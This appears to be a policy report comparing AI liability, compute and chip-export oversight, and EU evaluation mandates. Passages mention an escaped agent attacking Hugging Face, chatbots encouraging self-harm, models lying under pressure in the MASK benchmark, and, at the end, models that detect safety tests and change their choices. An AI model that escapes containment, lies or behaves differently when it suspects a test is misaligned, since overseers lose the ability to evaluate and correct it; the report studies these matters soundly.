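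One objection is that liability can discourage useful products, because a company captures only part of the benefit of what it sells. If a chatbot helps many distressed people and harms a few, the company may earn a few dollars from each person it helps and face millions in damages for each death. It could then make the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which would protect the company from lawsuits but abandon some people who needed to talk. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several American vaccine makers out of the market, and Congress responded in 1986 with a fund that compensates injured children without requiring them to prove fault.

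This is a strong argument against unlimited strict liability for every chatbot conversation. It is much weaker against liability for escaped agents, because Hugging Face got no benefit from the attack and OpenAI could run its tests in a better-isolated system. Under a negligence standard, a company can also protect itself by taking reasonable care, although a small developer may not be able to afford to prove in court that it did.

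### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product even when people use it over the internet. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in Europe. The company might still argue that the harm came from the content of ChatGPT's replies, because the directive does not treat information as a product.

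Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is probably right. These rules would have helped the families in California.

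Under the directive, people cannot claim for discrimination or purely financial loss alone, so it gives nothing to an applicant rejected by biased software. Only individuals can claim, which would exclude a company such as Hugging Face. Countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products, as the old directive allowed. But the new directive does not require insurance, so a catastrophe could still cost far more than a developer could pay.

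A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more kinds of victims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims about discriminatory hiring. It would have let courts order companies to disclose information about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Job applicants rejected by a discriminatory AI system still have to rely on national law and existing rules against discrimination.

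### Scoring liability

Liability gives companies a reason to fix faults they expect to pay for, so it can address causes that present harms and catastrophic risk share, such as weak safeguards and poor control of AI agents. It works less well when victims don't know who harmed them, as with biased hiring software and anonymous makers of sexual deepfakes.

Liability usually arises when someone who can sue is injured, so it covers deaths linked to chatbots well but near misses poorly. State officials may be able to act sooner under public nuisance and unfair competition law. Coverage is narrowed further because plaintiffs must prove their claims, including causation.

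The evidence that liability improves outcomes is modest. OpenAI changed ChatGPT after the Raines sued and promised better containment after the Hugging Face breach, but other pressures contributed, and nobody has shown that deaths or escapes fell. The main drawbacks of liability are the loss of useful products and the legal costs for small developers. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from reporting incidents.

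Dedicated rules would often prevent harm better than liability does. A law could require crisis referrals in every companion chatbot before any family had won a case, and a containment standard would apply before the first escape. Liability is still useful for failures that no legislator anticipated, and it is the only one of the five measures that pays victims.

Liability scores +2 for present harm, mainly because of the chatbot cases. It gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and a court can order a particular precaution. It scores +1 for catastrophic risk, because it can punish a company over warning signs but can't make it pay more than its assets are worth after a disaster. That score would fall towards 0 if California lost its case and legislators created no other way to sue over near misses.

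## Compute oversight: training thresholds and chip controls

A developer may be unable to pay the damages from a large enough disaster, so a government that wants to prevent one has to act beforehand. One way is to track computing power, or compute. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train the most capable models, and officials can find out who has those chips before a model exists.

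### Why regulators count chips

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it across a border at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute the easiest of the three to govern. Officials can count chips, keep them from particular buyers and detect the large data centres that house them. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

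A large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in three months. A developer that wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in that time would need about 32,000 chips. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 50 megawatts, as much as 40,000 American homes, and the electricity supplier would notice. Counting chips also avoids Kokotajlo's objection, because nobody has to understand the model that runs on them.

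Sastry and colleagues describe many uses for this information. Cloud companies could report large training runs, governments could keep an international register of chips, and manufacturers could design chips so that a risky run needs approval from several parties. They disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable, and some of the ideas need years of research. Governments have so far mostly chosen two simpler tools. They set a threshold of training compute above which legal duties apply, and they limit who may buy or rent chips.

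### Two models and two thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers that exceed a threshold have duties such as testing the model and reporting incidents.

Developers can estimate where a model will fall before they start training it:

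training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴. The table compares this model with a smaller and a larger one trained on the same amount of text.

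| Parameters | Training compute | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which anyone could download from July 2024, came in almost exactly these three sizes and used about 15 trillion tokens each. The EU's threshold covers only the largest of them, and California's covers none. A developer would have to train the 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens to cross California's threshold.

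Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula, so a model's total size can overstate its training compute. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. With 15 trillion tokens, its training compute is about 2.9 × 10²⁴, less than half that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

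### Harms below both lines

Many present harms come from systems far smaller than those the training thresholds cover. People have often adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual deepfakes. Its developers reported using 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to train an early version. At about 120 trillion useful operations a second, that is 6.5 × 10²² operations, or about 1/150 of the EU's threshold and 1/1,500 of California's.

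A fraudster can run a model with 8 billion parameters on a single gaming computer and use it to write convincing messages to thousands of people. Hiring software may need even less computing power, since some of it is little more than a statistical formula. The EU's AI Act covers hiring software through its list of high-risk uses, which has no compute threshold.

Computer crime shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security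 practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

Compute oversight does little to control the open models used in these attacks. Some may have exceeded a compute threshold during training, but a criminal who has downloaded a copy can remove its safeguards and run it privately. Resold access is easier to stop because a company that sells access to its model can check who its customers are and close accounts whose activity suggests criminal resale. This requires the company to monitor accounts, which chip controls and training thresholds don't cover.

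Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem either. To cover the model with 8 billion parameters, the EU would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 14, which would still miss Stable Diffusion and would bring in many models from universities and small companies.

Chatbots that encourage self-harm are a partial exception, because the most popular ones run on very large models. A law with a compute threshold can regulate them if its duties cover that kind of harm, but the duties in California's law mostly do not.

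### A threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. They want a rule that picks out the few models worth a closer look, and compute has practical advantages for that purpose. A developer knows its compute budget before training begins but may not discover what the model can do until months later. Calculating compute takes little work, and a threshold leaves small developers alone. Kembery (2024) criticises reliance on compute in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* but calls it a useful proxy that lets officials decide when to require further tests.

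Legislators can also provide ways to correct a compute threshold that misclassifies models. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should change its definition of a frontier model.

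The weakness is that the same capability needs less compute every year. Kembery cites an estimate that developers halve the compute needed for a given level of language ability every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. From this one can work out how long it takes for a capability that once needed 10²⁶ operations to need only 10²⁵:

8.4 months × log₂(10) ≈ 28 months

The range is 18 to 43 months. In about two years, developers could therefore match a model that California regulates today using a tenth of the compute, and California would not regulate the new model. The estimate predates the current use of AI in AI research, which Kembery thought might speed up these gains. He also warned that the gains might reach a limit.

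Some dangerous models can be trained with little compute. A small model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this by setting a separate reporting threshold for biological models at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heavy use after training also weakens thresholds. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the compute that trained the 70-billion-parameter model would let it write 45 trillion tokens. Its owner could have it attempt a hard problem thousands of times and keep the best answer, or run a large team of agents. Neither threshold counts this compute. Matias and Zhang think the law should consider an agent's autonomy and tools. They report that people had downloaded or deployed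 hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments.

This is a serious problem for training thresholds but a smaller one for compute oversight in general, because running thousands of agents also takes many chips. A regulator could count the chips a customer can use, whatever the customer does with them. The newest American export rule works roughly this way.

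### Chip export rules in December 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced.

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on licences to sell China chips up to roughly the level of the H200. It used to presume that it would refuse these licences, and now it considers each application separately (Federal Register, 2026). The seller must show that American customers are not waiting for the same chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment, and total sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers.

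That cap is generous. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, enough to train about 15 models at California's threshold simultaneously in three months. However, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence.

The government tightened the rules on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of buying them. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will rent out a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,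 where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of some advanced models.

Congress may soon go further. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three more bills to the annual defence bill, but none had become law by 5 December.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
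|---|---|
| Case-by-case licences for H200-class chips to China | In force since January |
| Licences for renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; data centres already doing this have until 17 February 2027 |
| Licences for chips sent to five more countries | In force since 19 November, with an exemption for American companies |
| AI Overwatch Act: no sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months | Bill |
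| Chip Security Act: location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Bill |
| MATCH Act: limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines | Bill |

### Checking customers and finding chips

The November rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who their customers are, including who owns them indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that compute becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, at one site or across several linked sites.

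With 760 H200s, a company would need a little over a year to reach the EU's training threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. The export rule is therefore stricter than either law in the amount of computing it allows, but it applies only to companies from certain countries.

These checks probably do little about present harms such as fraud, though a cloud company that knows its customers might notice a fraud ring among them. A fraud ring needs one or two chips, not 760, and the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, not what it does with the compute. The rule also exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use, because the bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. That exemption seems strange if one accepts Kasirzadeh's view that slow damage to public debate can accumulate into a catastrophe.

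Customer checks can't find a chip that someone has smuggled. At a Senate hearing in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. One method is to send a chip a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

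Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies in 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away by cable. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. CSET puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to identify the building, and it does not show who is renting the chip over the internet.

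The chip industry has argued about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia gave no start date and could drop this company policy at any time.

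The bill might not require timed signals. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, concludes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose any requirement.

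### What the controls have achieved

China has much less computing power than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but its main chip designer, Huawei, produces far fewer chips than Nvidia. The estimate compares only two sites, but it suggests that the controls have made chips scarce in China.

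Open-weight releases have made AI models less scarce. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cyberattack ability. These figures suggest that if a closed model gained a dangerous ability today, people could download a model with a similar ability by the middle of 2027.

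Distillation may partly explain why the gap in models is narrower than the gap in chips. A developer distils a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrow gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one reason among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Chip controls cannot stop distillation, because developers collect the answers through ordinary accounts.

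Smuggling and renting explain another part. The research firm SemiAnalysis says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. SemiAnalysis has also tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. This shows companies take the rule seriously, though some may only be waiting for licences.

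Nobody knows how capable Chinese models would be without the controls. The controls might account for all of a three-month gap, or they might have pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient and Huawei to improve its chips sooner. Even a large effect would not settle whether the controls reduce catastrophic risk. They make an attack by the Chinese state or its companies less likely to succeed, but they do nothing about an American model that escapes its developer. Supporters can argue that a longer lead would let American companies slow down and take more care, but a company whose closest rivals are also American has little reason to do so.

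### Who loses from compute oversight

Sastry and colleagues warn that controlling compute could concentrate power, and the November rule gives an example. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia can import advanced chips there without a licence if the required reports are filed, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption makes sense to officials worried about smuggling, but it also helps the companies that already own most of the world's AI chips.

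The risk to privacy depends on what officials ask to see. A count of chips and hours reveals little about anyone. But if a cloud company had to inspect its customers' work for signs of dangerous model training, it might see a hospital's patient records or a newspaper's sources. Sastry and colleagues recommend research into ways of verifying a training run without seeing its contents, and they would exclude small-scale computing from oversight.

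Current law restricts independent researchers fairly little. Few university laboratories use 760 advanced chips, and neither California nor the EU forbids anyone to release an open model. Stricter rules could do more damage, because researchers use open-weight models to examine how AI works and to check companies' claims, and they couldn't do much of this through a company's website alone. Banning the release of weights of models above some threshold would make misuse harder, but it would also make outsiders more dependent on the companies they want to study. The ban would not affect copies already downloaded.

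### Gas turbines beside data centres

Compute oversight could help people already harmed by air pollution from powering AI data centres. Some companies build data centres faster than the local grid can supply them, so they burn natural gas on site. In 2025 the AI company xAI ran gas turbines next to its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, near neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented opponents, counted up to 35 turbines and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The county later gave xAI a permit for 15.

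If each ton did $10,000 of damage to people's health, a figure chosen only for illustration, the turbines would do $12 million to $20 million of damage a year. Time magazine reported in 2025 that University of Tennessee researchers had found a 79 per cent rise in peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site. Higher peaks are concerning, but they do not establish how much more pollution people breathed on average.

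National estimates are much larger. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) projected that air pollution linked to American data centres could cost more than $20 billion a year in health damage by 2030. That is the top of the paper's range, and much of the pollution comes from grid power stations rather than on-site turbines. The researchers used a reduced-form model, so their estimates for individual neighbourhoods are less reliable than their comparisons between regions.

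A register of large data centres could make this pollution easier to find. If a company reports 200,000 chips that need 300 megawatts and the local utility supplies only 150, an inspector would know to look for turbines supplying the rest. The register would be more useful if companies also had to report their generators, fuel and emissions. The EU already makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy and water use, so requiring them to report air pollution too would be a small change.

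But reporting alone wouldn't reduce the pollution. The owner would have to fit equipment that removes nitrogen oxides or connect to a cleaner supply, and air-quality regulators can already require this through permits. With compute oversight, they would know where to look. A community would gain very little if its regulator already knows about the turbines and allows them.

### Scoring compute oversight

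Compute is a shared cause of the dangers of the most capable models, including weapons design and loss of control, but it has little to do with biased hiring or sexual deepfakes. Sastry and colleagues recommend using compute controls only where the danger justifies acting before any harm occurs. That also rules out using them for many present harms, since a city can correct a biased hiring tool after finding the bias.

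The two legal thresholds don't cover small models, and the export rule likewise doesn't cover customers with fewer than several hundred chips. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below the thresholds unless legislators revise them.

The best-supported effect of chip controls is that China has fewer advanced chips. There is no evidence that this has made anyone safer, and the small gap between Chinese and American models is a reason to doubt that it has. The controls mainly burden companies and researchers in countries that now need licences. They could also reduce privacy if officials start to inspect what people compute.

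In almost every case, dedicated rules would help victims of present harm more than compute oversight would. A ban on sexual deepfakes applies to image generators of any size, and an air permit directly limits emissions from a data center's turbines. But compute oversight has no good replacement for reducing catastrophic risk, because no other measure lets a government see a large training run before it is finished.

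Compute oversight scores 0 for present harm and +1 for catastrophic risk. The present-harm score could rise to +1 if regulators acted on reports of data-centre emissions. The catastrophic-risk score would rise to +2 if a government used its knowledge of chips to limit or stop a dangerous training run, but none of the current rules is designed to do this.

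## Evaluation mandates: the EU's rules for the largest models

A regulator can tell from a count of chips that a developer is training a very large model, but someone has to test the model to learn how it will behave. An evaluation mandate requires the developer to run such tests, and in the European Union a regulator can also run its own.

### What a test can measure

Researchers test AI models for capabilities, propensities and effects. A capability is something a skilled person can get a model to do, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. A propensity is something a model tends to do in a given situation, such as flattering a user who is wrong. An effect is a change in the lives of people who use the model or have it used on them.

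To measure the capability of a chatbot that might encourage self-harm, testers can check whether it knows the lethal dose of a medicine. To measure its propensity, they can write 1,000 conversations with an imaginary user in distress and count how often the chatbot makes things worse. To measure its effect, they would have to compare self-harm among its users with self-harm among similar people who don't use it. Only the last study measures the harm itself, and it can't start until people are using the chatbot.

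A randomised trial can measure some effects earlier. Researchers give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then compare how well each group does a task. They have run trials like this in biology, using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. But nobody can measure how often a model causes a catastrophe, so evidence about catastrophic risk comes almost entirely from measuring models' capabilities and propensities.

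### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. It must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and it must reduce the risks it finds. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

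The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it meets its legal duties in some other way. Meta refused to sign that month. A developer that follows the Code goes through these steps:

1. It lists the systemic risks its model might pose. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
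2. It tests the model for each risk before release and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the release date.
5. It monitors the model after release and updates the report, normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

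The third step has the same weakness as Illinois's audits, because each developer sets its own limits, but the EU's AI Office can dispute a limit it considers too generous.

### Manipulation and discrimination

Two of the four named risks include present harms. Criminals already use AI for cyberattacks, and some of what chatbots and propagandists do today is manipulation. But the Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that leads one teenager to despair doesn't fit that definition well, unless the developer considers all its users together.

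The Code also has a longer list of risks that developers must consider in the first step. It includes sexual images made without consent and risks to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. A developer has to test for these only if it concludes that they are systemic for its model.

| Present harm | Always tested? | On the longer list? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with AI help | Yes, if large enough | Yes, where they threaten critical infrastructure |
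| Mass political manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots encouraging self-harm | Only if it counts as manipulation | Yes, under public mental health |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Yes |
| Biased hiring decisions | No | Yes, under non-discrimination |

A developer has a fairly good legal argument for leaving biased hiring out of its systemic risk assessment. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a simple statistical formula can discriminate against women. One could answer that a very capable model spreads the same bias to thousands of employers at once. That reach depends on the model's popularity and perhaps on its capabilities. Under the Code, the developer is the first to judge whether biased hiring counts as a systemic risk.

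Biased hiring software falls under a different part of the Act, which will require suppliers of high-risk systems to test them and examine their data for bias, whatever the size of the model. However, the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Developers of the largest models therefore have to test for manipulation more than two years before suppliers have to test hiring software for discrimination.

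### What outsiders can check

The Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, alongside the developer's own staff. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exemption could matter a lot while so few organisations can do the work, though the assessors already inside Anthropic and OpenAI might qualify. After release, the developer must also give some independent researchers free access to study the model.

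The public sees much less, because developers only have to publish a summary of their report, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The public might not learn, for example, how a model performed on a manipulation test.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give it access to the model, including the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the office can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.

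The office can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 people.

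### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to evaluate and reduce risk. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

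The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. They went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright separately, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). A company that gives a false or misleading answer risks a fine.

Ten days later a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that it was high time for AI companies "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

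These steps show that the AI Office is willing to use its new powers, but requesting documents is the mildest of those powers. The office can learn from a company's answers which tests the company ran and what it concluded. To find out whether the tests were any good, the office would have to repeat some of them, as the researchers in Gujarat did with the pollution readings.

### Tests before release in the United States

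No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before release. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to give the government the results of some safety tests. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models only by agreement with their developers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* records a test that the center's predecessor ran with its British counterpart in 2024. Politico reported that the center was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, even though Trump had banned agencies from working with the company. Reuters summarised the story in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026) but could not confirm it.

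California comes closest to a mandate for frontier models. A large developer must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when it releases a model. The developer chooses the tests, so a weak plan satisfies the law. Stricter requirements apply to some narrower products.

| Test | Who requires it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, catastrophic risk | California, but the developer chooses the tests | Catastrophic |
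| Federal tests of frontier models | Nobody; developers volunteer | Catastrophic |
| Bias audit of hiring software | New York City, before an employer uses the tool | Present |
| Safety and effectiveness of many AI medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration, before sale | Present |

A developer can also stop volunteering its models for testing. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examine Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The institute did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but a government that relies on voluntary cooperation can't be sure of access to the model that worries it most.

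Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the proposed penalty at up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million.

### What developers publish

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues counted how often developers report tests for ordinary social harms. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, most by independent researchers. They scored each on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance across groups, privacy and environmental cost. They also interviewed developers.

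They found that developers' reports on these subjects were sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Independent researchers covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. Developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or the law required them.

Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so their count can't show whether developers publish those more often. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that only three of seven leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. The two studies count different things, but neither suggests that developers routinely publish thorough tests.

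The interviews are the best argument for a mandate, since developers admit that they respond to legal requirements. The findings also suggest that a mandate should cover information outsiders can't get. Outsiders can test a public chatbot for bias, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or where its data came from. A law that required developers to disclose this information would add more than one that required them to repeat bias tests that universities already run.

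The study measures only what developers disclose about the models themselves. A company may run a test and keep the result private. A model with a low bias score may also still cause harm when an employer uses it carelessly. Reuel and colleagues distinguish tests of a model from studies of trust, inequality and other effects on society, which depend on how people use the model.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

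*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, examined whether popular safety tests measure anything different from general ability. Their work is a reason to doubt that a single test can measure both kinds of risk. Such a test would make a mandate simple to write.

They first gave each of several dozen models an ability score by combining its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then compared the ranking of models by ability with their ranking on each safety test, using a rank correlation:

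correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. A result of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. The table uses made-up ranks for five models, with 5 as the best.

| Model | Ability | Truthfulness test | Bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |
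| E | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The squared differences for truthfulness add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For bias they add up to 26, which gives −0.3. A regulator who already has the ability score therefore learns little from the truthfulness test, while the bias test measures something else.

Ren and colleagues found high correlations with ability for many real tests, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge. Correlations were low or negative for some tests of bias and of resistance to malicious requests. Knowledge useful for making weapons rose with ability, so more capable models were more dangerous on that measure. The paper's title refers to companies passing off ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety.

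An improvement that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable. If a more capable model makes fewer medical mistakes, for example, patients benefit. But the developer would have built that model anyway, so the improvement should not count as an effect of a safety mandate.

A single score for both risks would be worse, because a gain on one could hide a loss on the other. Suppose a new model improves from 60 to 80 on everyday accuracy and falls from 80 to 60 on refusing to help with weapons. Its average stays at 70, and a regulator who saw only the average would conclude that nothing had changed. The two risks need separate tests, and a developer should not be able to offset a bad result on one with a good result on the other.

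*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) later tried to separate honesty from ability. It first established what a model believed by asking it neutrally, then pressured it to say something else. A model that gave a false answer in both cases was mistaken, and one that changed its answer under pressure was lying. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. The result supports the earlier criticism of truthfulness tests and shows that researchers can design a test that measures honesty separately from ability.

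### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's software recognised a laboratory test and changed its behaviour to suit. AI models can now do something similar without anyone programming them to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The institute found that models now often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

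Developers first measured this by reading what models wrote. Fortune (2025) reported in October that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one automated assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic now also uses tools that detect what a model represents internally but doesn't write down. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from one such assessment, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent.

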